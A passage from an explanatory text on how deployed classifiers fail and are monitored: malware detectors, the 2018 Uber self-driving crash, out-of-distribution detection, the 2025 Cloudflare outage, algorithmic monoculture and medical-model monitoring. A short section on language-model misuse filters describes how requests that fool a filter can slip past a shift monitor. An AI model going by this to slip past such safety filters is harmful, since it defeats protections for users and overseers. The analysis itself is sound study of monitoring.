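Frequent retraining also shortens the time opponents have to exploit each weakness. If they need five days to find a program that evades detection, a detector that changes every 30 days leaves them 25 days to use it, and one that changes every week leaves them two. Some bot-detection services send out updates within minutes for this reason. But a new version fixes a weakness only if its training data include the missed programs with the right labels, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

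Features that are hard to fake could reduce the need for labels. Kamol and colleagues combined what an app's file contains, what the app does when it runs and how its functions call each other, so an opponent would have to disguise all three. This raised the F1 score of the boosted trees in 2018–2025 from 0.36 to 0.48, which is still poor. The approach also covers fewer apps. The researchers had to drop over 40% of their initial set of about 1.5 million because at least one of the three kinds of data was missing or unusable.

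### Filters against misuse of language models

AI companies have the same problem with misuse filters, classifiers that check requests to a language model or its answers and block harmful content. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a filter's latest scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two sets differ too much. Across four filters, it detected 87% of the shifts, after about 40 steps on average. But Leong created most of these shifts by replacing harmless text with harmful text, so the result doesn't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. A request that fools the filter gets a score that looks harmless, so the monitor may miss it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had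 paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause also limits opponents' attempts, because a general release lets anyone test the filters repeatedly.

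## The 2018 Uber test-car crash and fixed categories

Malware authors search for programs that a detector will get wrong, but a classifier in a car can meet such a case by accident, with only seconds to respond. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

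### The last six seconds

The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software then gave each object a goal based on its category. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software predicted each object's path from its goal and earlier positions.

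Whenever an object's category changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" category, so it predicted that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

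The Board's final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
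| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, passing her on that side was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

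The pedestrian's earlier positions would have been enough to predict the collision. By the NTSB's measurements, she walked about 10 feet in the 1.7 seconds before she entered the left lane. At that pace she would cross the lane and reach the car's path about 1.5 seconds before the car arrived, which is what happened. The car was still 243 feet away when she entered the left lane, and it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

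Those limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and a cap on how quickly braking could increase. If avoiding a collision required more, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and expected the operator in the driver's seat to take over in a real emergency. The software did not alert her when this delay began. If the danger remained after the delay and braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

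In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The one-second wait probably mattered less than the late recognition. If the car had braked immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact and within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength.

### The NTSB's finding on cause

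The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than the classifier. It attributed that failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

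The Board concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. It cited poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to an automated system that rarely fails. The other contributing factors it named were that Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing.

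Uber could have anticipated that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered people doing this. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one. The company filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result with a real car and a dummy.

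After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second wait, permitted hard braking to reduce the force of an impact and reactivated Volvo's system. Uber reported that, in a simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the collision. But its engineers knew about this crash when they wrote that software, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar cases.

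### Why an unfamiliar object can get a confident label

Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each category and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With K categories, the probability of category k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to 1, so if the developers provided no category for unknown objects, all of the probability goes to the listed categories.

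Suppose a classifier knows only vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, and a mattress is lying on the road. Its shape and size happen to resemble a vehicle more than the other two:

| Category | Raw score z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Bicycle | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If all three scores were 10 points lower because the mattress looked very little like anything in the training data, the probabilities would be the same. Good calibration on held-out data would not prevent this if those data contained no mattresses.

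A classifier can become more confident as inputs become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. When an input moves far enough from the training data in one direction, such a network behaves like a single linear formula, so the gaps between its scores usually keep growing. If the mattress's scores tripled to 12, 3 and 0, the probability of "vehicle" would be 99.99%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra category stops confidence from growing this way. A mattress on an ordinary road may not be far enough from the training data for the guarantee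 to help.

A more common problem is that training doesn't push a classifier to learn what makes an unfamiliar object different. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that a model trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane that has one of the features the model relies on. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that a standard method for detecting unfamiliar images had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

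Uber's software had an "other" category and used it repeatedly, so overconfidence can't fully explain the Tempe crash. The more serious fault was how the software handled the categories.

### How a label becomes an action

Suppose a classifier gives an object a 45% probability of being a vehicle, 35% a bicycle and 20% a pedestrian. If it passes on only the most probable category, the planning code receives "vehicle", just as it would if the probability were 99%. The code predicts that the object will stay in its lane, so the car doesn't slow down. A moment later the probabilities are 38%, 42% and 20%. The evidence has hardly changed, but the label is now "bicycle", and software like Uber's would discard the object's tracking history.

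Code that kept all the probabilities could apply the bank's cost formula. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake once the probability of a collision reaches 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Even if only one pedestrian in 100 would step into the car's path, a 20% probability that the object is a pedestrian means a collision risk of 0.2%, so the car should brake.

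With costs like these, a car would often brake needlessly, and sudden braking can cause other accidents. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with test cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they show why a developer would worry about it.

### Declining to classify

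Another remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer, known as a reject option. Let a wrong label cost 1, a correct label cost nothing and a refusal cost c. If the most probable category has probability p_max, choosing it costs 1 − p_max on average. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

p_max ≤ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in this form. In a two-category example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c = 0.2, so the classifier answers only if the probability of one category is above 80%.

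The rule would not have helped with the mattress. At c = 0.2, a probability of 93.6% is well above the limit, so the classifier would still output "vehicle". *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. *Removable Defects* (2026) adds that if a classifier and the detector meant to catch its mistakes share a blind spot, even the best decision rule can't help, because it never receives the necessary information.

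A refusal also has to lead to something useful. A malware detector can quarantine a doubtful app until someone checks it, but a car at 45 mph travels 66 feet every second, so it can't wait that long. Uber's one-second wait was in effect a refusal that passed the decision to the operator without alerting her.

### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input seems and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence, and others measure how far the network's internal features for an input are from those for the training examples.

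These methods often miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, setting the threshold so that each accepted 95% of familiar images. Detectors based on the classifiers' confidence missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. The researchers explain that doubt about which category is right differs from doubt about whether any category fits. A classifier may be unsure how to label a photo of a cat beside a dog, even though both are familiar, yet it can confidently label an unfamiliar airplane as a cat.

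Adding an "anything else" category helps only if its training examples resemble the inputs the classifier receives later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known categories.

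A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network. Detection improved as accuracy rose to the standard version's 76%, then declined as accuracy rose further. The decline was small, so the safest conclusion is that the additional accuracy did not help. No detector was best for every version.

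Published results can also be too optimistic. Developers sometimes fit a detector using samples of unfamiliar images, then test it on other images from the same collection. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested detectors on collections not used for fitting. On one benchmark, a detector's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.81 of a method with nothing to tune. On another, it fell from 0.99 to 0.92, slightly better than the untuned method's 0.89. The detectors had partly learned to recognise a particular collection rather than unfamiliar images in general.

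Results can be worse outside image recognition. *MOOD* (2026) is a benchmark of 264 tests on models that predict the properties of materials. In those tests, the best detector that needed no labelled examples of unfamiliar materials had an average AUC of 0.53.

A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful in a car. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a standard method had an AUC of 0.91 on lidar scans containing unexpected objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. To catch 95% of the lidar points on those objects, the method had to flag 37% of all ordinary points. In a scan with 100,000 points, 100 of them on an unexpected object, it would produce 95 correct flags and about 37,000 false ones. A car could ignore isolated flags and look for clusters, but it would still have many false alarms.

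For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) made the test more realistic by recording real driving at night and in clear weather, rain and snow. They trained models on 19 categories, then tested them on scenes that also contained objects outside those categories, such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. They concluded that unseen objects "remain a major challenge" for current systems.

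### Limits that better detectors cannot remove

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, and gives conditions under which a method can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning to detect them can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. A detector learns from familiar inputs, and unfamiliar ones may turn up in any region it has wrongly marked as safe.

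Watching the inputs after deployment does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose a detector's threshold is set so that 5% of familiar inputs exceed it, and the share of inputs above it then rises to 14.5%. Fog may have made familiar objects look stranger. Or 10% of inputs may now be unknown objects, all with scores like those of the strangest familiar ones, since

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

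*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the two situations can produce identical unlabelled data, so no method can tell them apart without labels. If the detector raises its threshold to bring false alarms in the fog down from 14.5% to 5%, it will flag only 34% of the inputs it flagged before. In the other situation, it would therefore catch only 34% of the unknown objects. If it leaves the threshold alone, it will catch them all, but the false alarm rate in fog will stay at 14.5%. Unless the developers get labels, they have to choose between missing unknown objects and accepting more false alarms.

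### Acting safely without a name

A self-driving car can avoid an object without classifying it. One approach divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which are occupied and how their contents are moving. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) describes how such grids can represent objects of any shape, and combines them with information about individual objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats gaps in the visible road surface as possible obstacles. Either approach could have represented the woman with the bicycle as something solid on the road without assigning her to a category. But the software would still have had to track her movement to predict that she would enter the car's lane.

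These designs have their own drawbacks. Detailed grids require a lot of computing, and a plastic bag or a cloud of smoke can occupy space without being dangerous to hit. Zoox recalled its robotaxi software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse the cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

A car can also detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 robotaxis whose software might slow down for standing water it detected on faster roads but not stop. An empty car had driven into a flooded section of road this way in April, and Waymo added restrictions for bad weather the same day. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars later drove into closed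 motorway construction zones at least 13 times, and that the company kept them off motorways while it worked on a fix. Keeping cars away from situations their software can't handle is crude, but it works without the software having to recognise those situations.

Braking can also reduce the harm when a car can no longer avoid a collision. Motor1 reports that in January 2026 a child ran out from behind a parked SUV into the path of a Waymo car. According to Waymo, the car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit the child. Uber's 2018 software would not have braked hard in that situation if it had calculated that it could not stop in time.

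## The 2025 Cloudflare outage and the classifier as software

In the Tempe crash, much of the fault lay in the software that acted on the classifier's labels. On 18 November 2025, a fault in the software that supplied inputs to a Cloudflare classifier made many websites unreachable for about three hours. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and filtering out attacks. About 20% of all websites use it, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025).

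### A score for every request

When someone opens a page on one of these websites, Cloudflare's servers receive the request first. A module called Bot Management estimates whether the request came from a person or a bot (an automated program). Some bots are useful, such as search engine crawlers, but others try stolen passwords or copy whole sites.

Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines* describes the main model as a supervised classifier. It uses features of the request, such as its headers, signals from the browser and facts about the session, to estimate the probability that the sender is human. The software converts this probability to a score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot signals*, a score of 1 means an automated request, 2 to 29 means a likely bot, and higher scores mean a likely human. Each customer sets its own threshold and decides what to do with the score. A shop might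 block every request that scores below 30, for example.

The model itself rarely changed. Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models* lists nine fixed versions between early 2019 and mid-2025, with a gap of two years between the sixth and seventh. Version 9 had been the default since May 2025. But the servers also needed a "feature file", which listed the traits the model used to make its predictions. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its servers each time so that the system could respond to new kinds of bot.

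### How a permission change stopped the traffic

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, explained the failure the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The query that built the feature file retrieved a list of a table's columns from a database. The database system stored the underlying data in a second location, which had been hidden from the query's account in such listings. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making that location visible to control access more precisely. Because the query did not specify a location, it now returned columns from both, filling the file with duplicates.

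To run faster, the software on the servers reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model used about 60, well below this limit, but the new file contained more than 200. (Prince writes that the file doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.) The software checked the limit, but the code that loaded the file used a shortcut that stops the program when a check fails. The program crashed, and visitors saw an error page.

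| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two other services to an older version of the software |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files |
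| 14:30 | A known good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare knew within minutes that something was wrong but needed two hours to find the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were updating the database cluster in stages, and only the updated parts produced bad files. When half the cluster was up to date, each new file had an even chance of being bad, and a good one could bring the network back for five minutes. These recoveries made the outage look like a possible attack, since internal errors don't usually come and go this way.

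By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs entirely outside the company's network. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks, in which thousands of hijacked devices flood a target with traffic. Some engineers therefore suspected that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

### An error page or a score of zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. The new version crashed. The old version kept running, but it failed to compute bot scores and gave every request a score of zero.

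In Cloudflare's documentation, a score of zero means "not computed", but a rule that blocks scores below 30 also blocks zero. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests, 700 from people and 300 from bots, and its rule normally blocks 270 of the bot requests and 7 of the human ones. If every score is zero, the rule blocks all 1,000. Its sensitivity rises from 90% to 100%, so a report that counted only blocked bots would show an improvement even though the rule also blocked every request from a person.

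The old version failed silently because a missing value looked like an ordinary number, as when the bank's software read a blank country field as "not abroad". A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone in. Customers on the old version who didn't use bot scores in their rules saw no effect. The new version's failure was easier for Cloudflare to notice but did more damage. At 13:05, engineers moved two services to the old version because it did less harm there, even though it had the same fault.

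A crash can still be better than a wrong answer. If the limit had been 1,000 features, the software might have accepted the duplicates. It isn't clear what Cloudflare's model would then have done, but the bank's formula shows what could happen. If its software read both features twice and added their contributions each time, the foreign payment with a fraud probability of 17% would get

z = −6 + 2 × (0.7 × 4 + 1.6) = 2.8

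and a probability of 94%. Nothing would crash, and the bank would start blocking or investigating genuine payments.

### Failing open or closed

When a filter stops working, the surrounding software can let everything through, which engineers call failing open, or let nothing through, which they call failing closed. Cloudflare's new proxy in effect failed closed, and so did Access, the company's service for logging in to private applications. For Access this was probably the right choice, since failing open would have admitted people without checking who they were, but most operators of public websites would rather serve a few bots than turn every visitor away.

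The bank's cost formula can help to make this choice. Without a score, the best available estimate for any request is the overall share of bots, b. If blocking a person costs C_FP and admitting a bot costs C_FN, failing closed is cheaper when

b > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a news site loses 10 cents for each reader it blocks and 2 cents for each bot it serves. It should fail closed only if more than 83% of its requests come from bots. If a login page loses 50 cents for each customer it blocks and $5 for each bot it admits, it should fail closed once bots make up more than 9% of requests. The share of bots can rise quickly if bot operators notice that the filter is off.

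Some customers made this choice themselves during the outage. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that organisations began sending visitors directly to their own servers at around 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. Their sites worked again, but without Cloudflare's bot filter and more slowly for distant visitors. For the social network X, the network delay from Tokyo rose from about 1 millisecond to 112.

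Some organisations stayed off Cloudflare for a day or more. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, listed questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. A temporary decision to fail open can easily become permanent if nobody is responsible for reversing it.

### The risk in frequent updates

The fault reached the servers through the channel meant to keep the bot detector up to date. Prince defends the speed of that channel by arguing that attackers, like malware authors, change their tactics quickly. But a file every five minutes means about 105,000 files a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of bringing down the network, the chance of at least one such failure a year would be about 10%. Real faults tend to follow changes elsewhere rather than occur at random, but more frequent updates still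 need more reliable checks.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and that its system automatically restored the old version if something went wrong. Configuration changes, including the feature file, skipped these stages and could reach most of the network within seconds.

Engineers at Google had warned about this kind of problem ten years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They borrowed the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the extra work that shortcuts create later. They estimated that a mature machine learning system might be at most 5% machine learning code. The rest collects data, computes features, moves files and connects the parts, and developers often test it less.

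Two of their warnings apply closely to Cloudflare. The first is that when one team's model depends on data that another team controls, even an improvement to the data can break the model. The permission change was such an improvement. The second is that developers often treat configuration as an afterthought. Sculley and colleagues recommended automatic checks of basic facts about a configuration, and their first example was the number of features. Cloudflare had such a check, but ran it on the live servers after the file had reached them, and had not planned for the check to fail.

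### When training and live features differ

A fault in the feature software can also make a model's predictions wrong, even when neither the model nor the world has changed. This usually happens because one program computes the features for training and another computes them for live cases. Engineers call the resulting difference training-serving skew.

Take the bank's feature r, the amount of a payment divided by the card's usual amount. Suppose the data scientists computed the usual amount over 90 days, but the payment software uses only the last seven, to save time. A cardholder who normally spends $50 has just bought a plane ticket, so the seven-day average is $200. A thief then spends $400 abroad:

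| | Training code | Live code |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | $50 | $200 |
| r | 8 | 2 |
| z | 1.2 | −3.0 |
| Probability of fraud | 77% | 5% |

The bank's threshold is 10%, so the live system lets the payment through. The held-out test could not have revealed the problem, because the training code computed the features for that test too. To find it, the bank would have to run some live payments through both programs and compare the results.

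*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), a review of 50 studies of practitioners, reports that this kind of mismatch is common and that many teams lack the tools to detect it. Poor communication contributes. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021) asked practitioners what information teams had failed to share. Of the mismatches involving training data, 62% concerned missing details about data preparation. One interviewee described a prototype whose complicated data pipeline no longer existed once the model was in use.

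Retraining may not fix a broken feature. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) points out that if the fault has corrupted the new training data, it has probably corrupted the held-out data too. The retrained model can then pass its test and still do badly in use, so developers need to check the data separately from the model.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Having servers in hundreds of cities protects Cloudflare against a fire or power cut in any one of them, but it didn't protect against the bad file, because every server ran similar software and received the same file. Copies of a classifier can also fail together, even when nothing crashes. If three different models each misjudge 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong on 0.1% of cases. Three copies of the same model, given the same inputs, will all be wrong on the same 10%.

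This matters to anyone who hopes for a second opinion, such as a job applicant or a patient whose hospital uses the same sepsis model as hundreds of others. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails them. They measure how concentrated the failures are with the ratio

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

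H is 1 if failures are independent. For the three copies above it is 0.1 / 0.001, or 100.

Models can fail together without being identical. In experiments on German credit records and US census data, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained sets of models either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing examples generally raised H but hardly changed the models' error rates, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared pretrained model.

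Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found the same pattern in commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three competing products on each of 11 datasets. The fourth column below multiplies the three error rates:

| Task (dataset) | Error rates | All three wrong | If errors were independent |
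|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Better models didn't help much. When Amazon's product improved on the last dataset, it corrected 78 cases that all three products had got wrong, but it also created 78 new cases that all three got wrong.

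Models may fail on the same cases because they share methods, but some cases are also harder for everybody. Toups and colleagues found more joint failures on faces that human labellers disagreed about, although the products also failed together on some clear ones. On a set of 656 skin images, two dermatologists made the same mistakes more often, relative to chance, than two models did. Replacing a model with human experts therefore may not give people an independent second opinion.

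### Applicants whom every employer rejects

These studies counted errors on test data, whereas *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a separate classifier for each type of job compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and usually a rejection. The company kept game results for 330 days, so someone who applied for several jobs in a year was judged on largely the same data each time.

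Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. The average rejection rate was 42%, so if the decisions were independent, only about 1 in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected from all of them. This comparison is rough because people who apply for ten jobs may choose harder ones, but a more careful baseline that used each position's own rejection rate also predicted fewer people rejected from every position than there actually were.

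For contrast, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce, which they take as a sign that a shared vendor causes the extra rejections. But the earlier researchers had made their invented applicants equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and employers using entirely separate methods might still agree about who is weak.

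The researchers could also rerun the classifiers, since the same games always produce the same score. They tested 939 applicants against 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But when simulated applicants applied only for jobs related to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

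Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that such figures don't show that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If three people compete for two jobs, one of them will be unemployed whichever algorithms the employers use. An employer whose favourite candidate takes another job will move down the list, so someone rejected by one employer may still be hired by another.

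This reply is strong where the number of places is fixed, although a shared algorithm can still change who is left out. It doesn't apply to a bot filter, a fraud alarm or a sepsis alert. A website can admit one more visitor without turning another away, so when every site wrongly blocks the same person, no one else gains a place.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, also prove that a group of employers can make worse hires by all using one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them would use alone. When employers assess candidates separately, a good candidate whom one underrates may impress the next, but a shared ranking repeats its mistake for every employer. But Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find that a common algorithm gives more applicants their first choice of job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that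 sharing one algorithm loses information and suggest combining many algorithms into one shared score, but doubt whether this is practical.

### What Cloudflare changed

On the day of the outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from outsiders, and add more switches for turning off a faulty feature everywhere. By spring 2026, Cloudflare said it had finished a larger programme of repairs. If a server now receives a feature file it can't read, it keeps using the previous one, which the company calls failing stale. If there is no previous file, it fails open and lets the traffic through. An old file makes the bot detector slightly less current, but this does much less harm than an outage. The servers need to raise an alarm when they reject a file, though, or the detector could run on old data for months without anyone noticing.

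Configuration changes now also go out in stages, which are monitored automatically, and the old version is restored if a stage goes badly. If the first stage covered 1% of traffic for five minutes, a file that crashed every server it reached would cause as much lost traffic as a three-second failure of the whole network, instead of a three-hour one.

Staged release works only if the monitoring measures the right thing. A count of error pages would have caught the crash in the new proxy but not the scores of zero in the old one. To catch those, Cloudflare would have had to monitor the scores or the share of visitors its customers were blocking. The first customers to receive a change must also use the feature it affects. Cloudflare releases some changes to its free customers first, which can't reveal a fault in a feature that only paying customers have.

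These checks became more important in August 2026, when Cloudflare began retraining the bot model continuously instead of releasing fixed versions months or years apart. According to Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, each new version first runs in shadow mode, and Cloudflare compares signals such as how many visitors pass its tests for humans. A version that would treat real people worse doesn't go live. Customers can refuse the updates and keep a fixed model, though Cloudflare warns that the model may become less accurate. Customers who accept the updates have to recheck their thresholds from time to time because the scores can shift.

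Every stage adds delay, which gives attackers more time, so engineers will be tempted to skip stages when a threat is urgent. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first. It affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes and began with a change that engineers sent everywhere at once to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw.

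## Monitoring and updating medical models

A hospital has to wait for its patients' outcomes to judge a new version of a model, and doctors who act on a prediction may change the outcome. Cloudflare can judge a new version of its bot detector within minutes, because a bad one soon produces error pages or blocks real visitors. Replacing a medical model also takes longer, because a significant change to a medical device usually requires a regulator's approval.

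### An alarm for a nausea calculator

Many patients feel sick or vomit after an anaesthetic, and risk calculators can help doctors decide who should get preventive drugs. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, tested how a monitor would have performed on such a calculator during the pandemic. Using records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, they trained a random forest on operations from January 2018 to May 2019 and froze it. They then replayed the later records in order, without showing doctors the predictions, and started the monitor in mid-December 2019.

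The monitor is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method with roots in factory quality control. Each patient adds the difference between the outcome y, which is 1 for nausea and 0 for none, and the expected risk p. In its simplest form, the chart plots

C(t) = max over s of | Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) |, summing from patient s to patient t

where t is the latest patient and s can be any earlier one. The monitor raises an alarm when C(t) exceeds a limit. While the expected risks are right, the positive and negative differences roughly cancel out. If patients start to have nausea more often than expected, the sum grows. Because the formula tries every starting point, a long quiet period doesn't dilute a recent change. The chart can also weight each difference by the patient's predicted risk, which helps it detect a change that mainly affects high-risk patients.

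Feng, Gossmann and colleagues estimated p from the outcomes of earlier patients with similar scores, beginning with the first 200, rather than taking it directly from the calculator. The chart therefore detects a change in the calculator's reliability, but not an error that has been constant from the start.

A lower limit means faster detection but more false alarms. Suppose every patient has a 30% risk of nausea and the hospital monitors 400 patients with a constant limit. The standard theory of random walks gives roughly these figures:

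| Chance of a false alarm | Limit | Patients needed to detect a rise to 40% | Patients needed to detect a rise to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 180 | 90 |
| 5% | 23 | 230 | 115 |
| 1% | 28 | 280 | 140 |

The average excess per patient is 0.1 or 0.2, and the delay is the limit divided by that excess. A chance run of nausea just before the change can shorten the delay.

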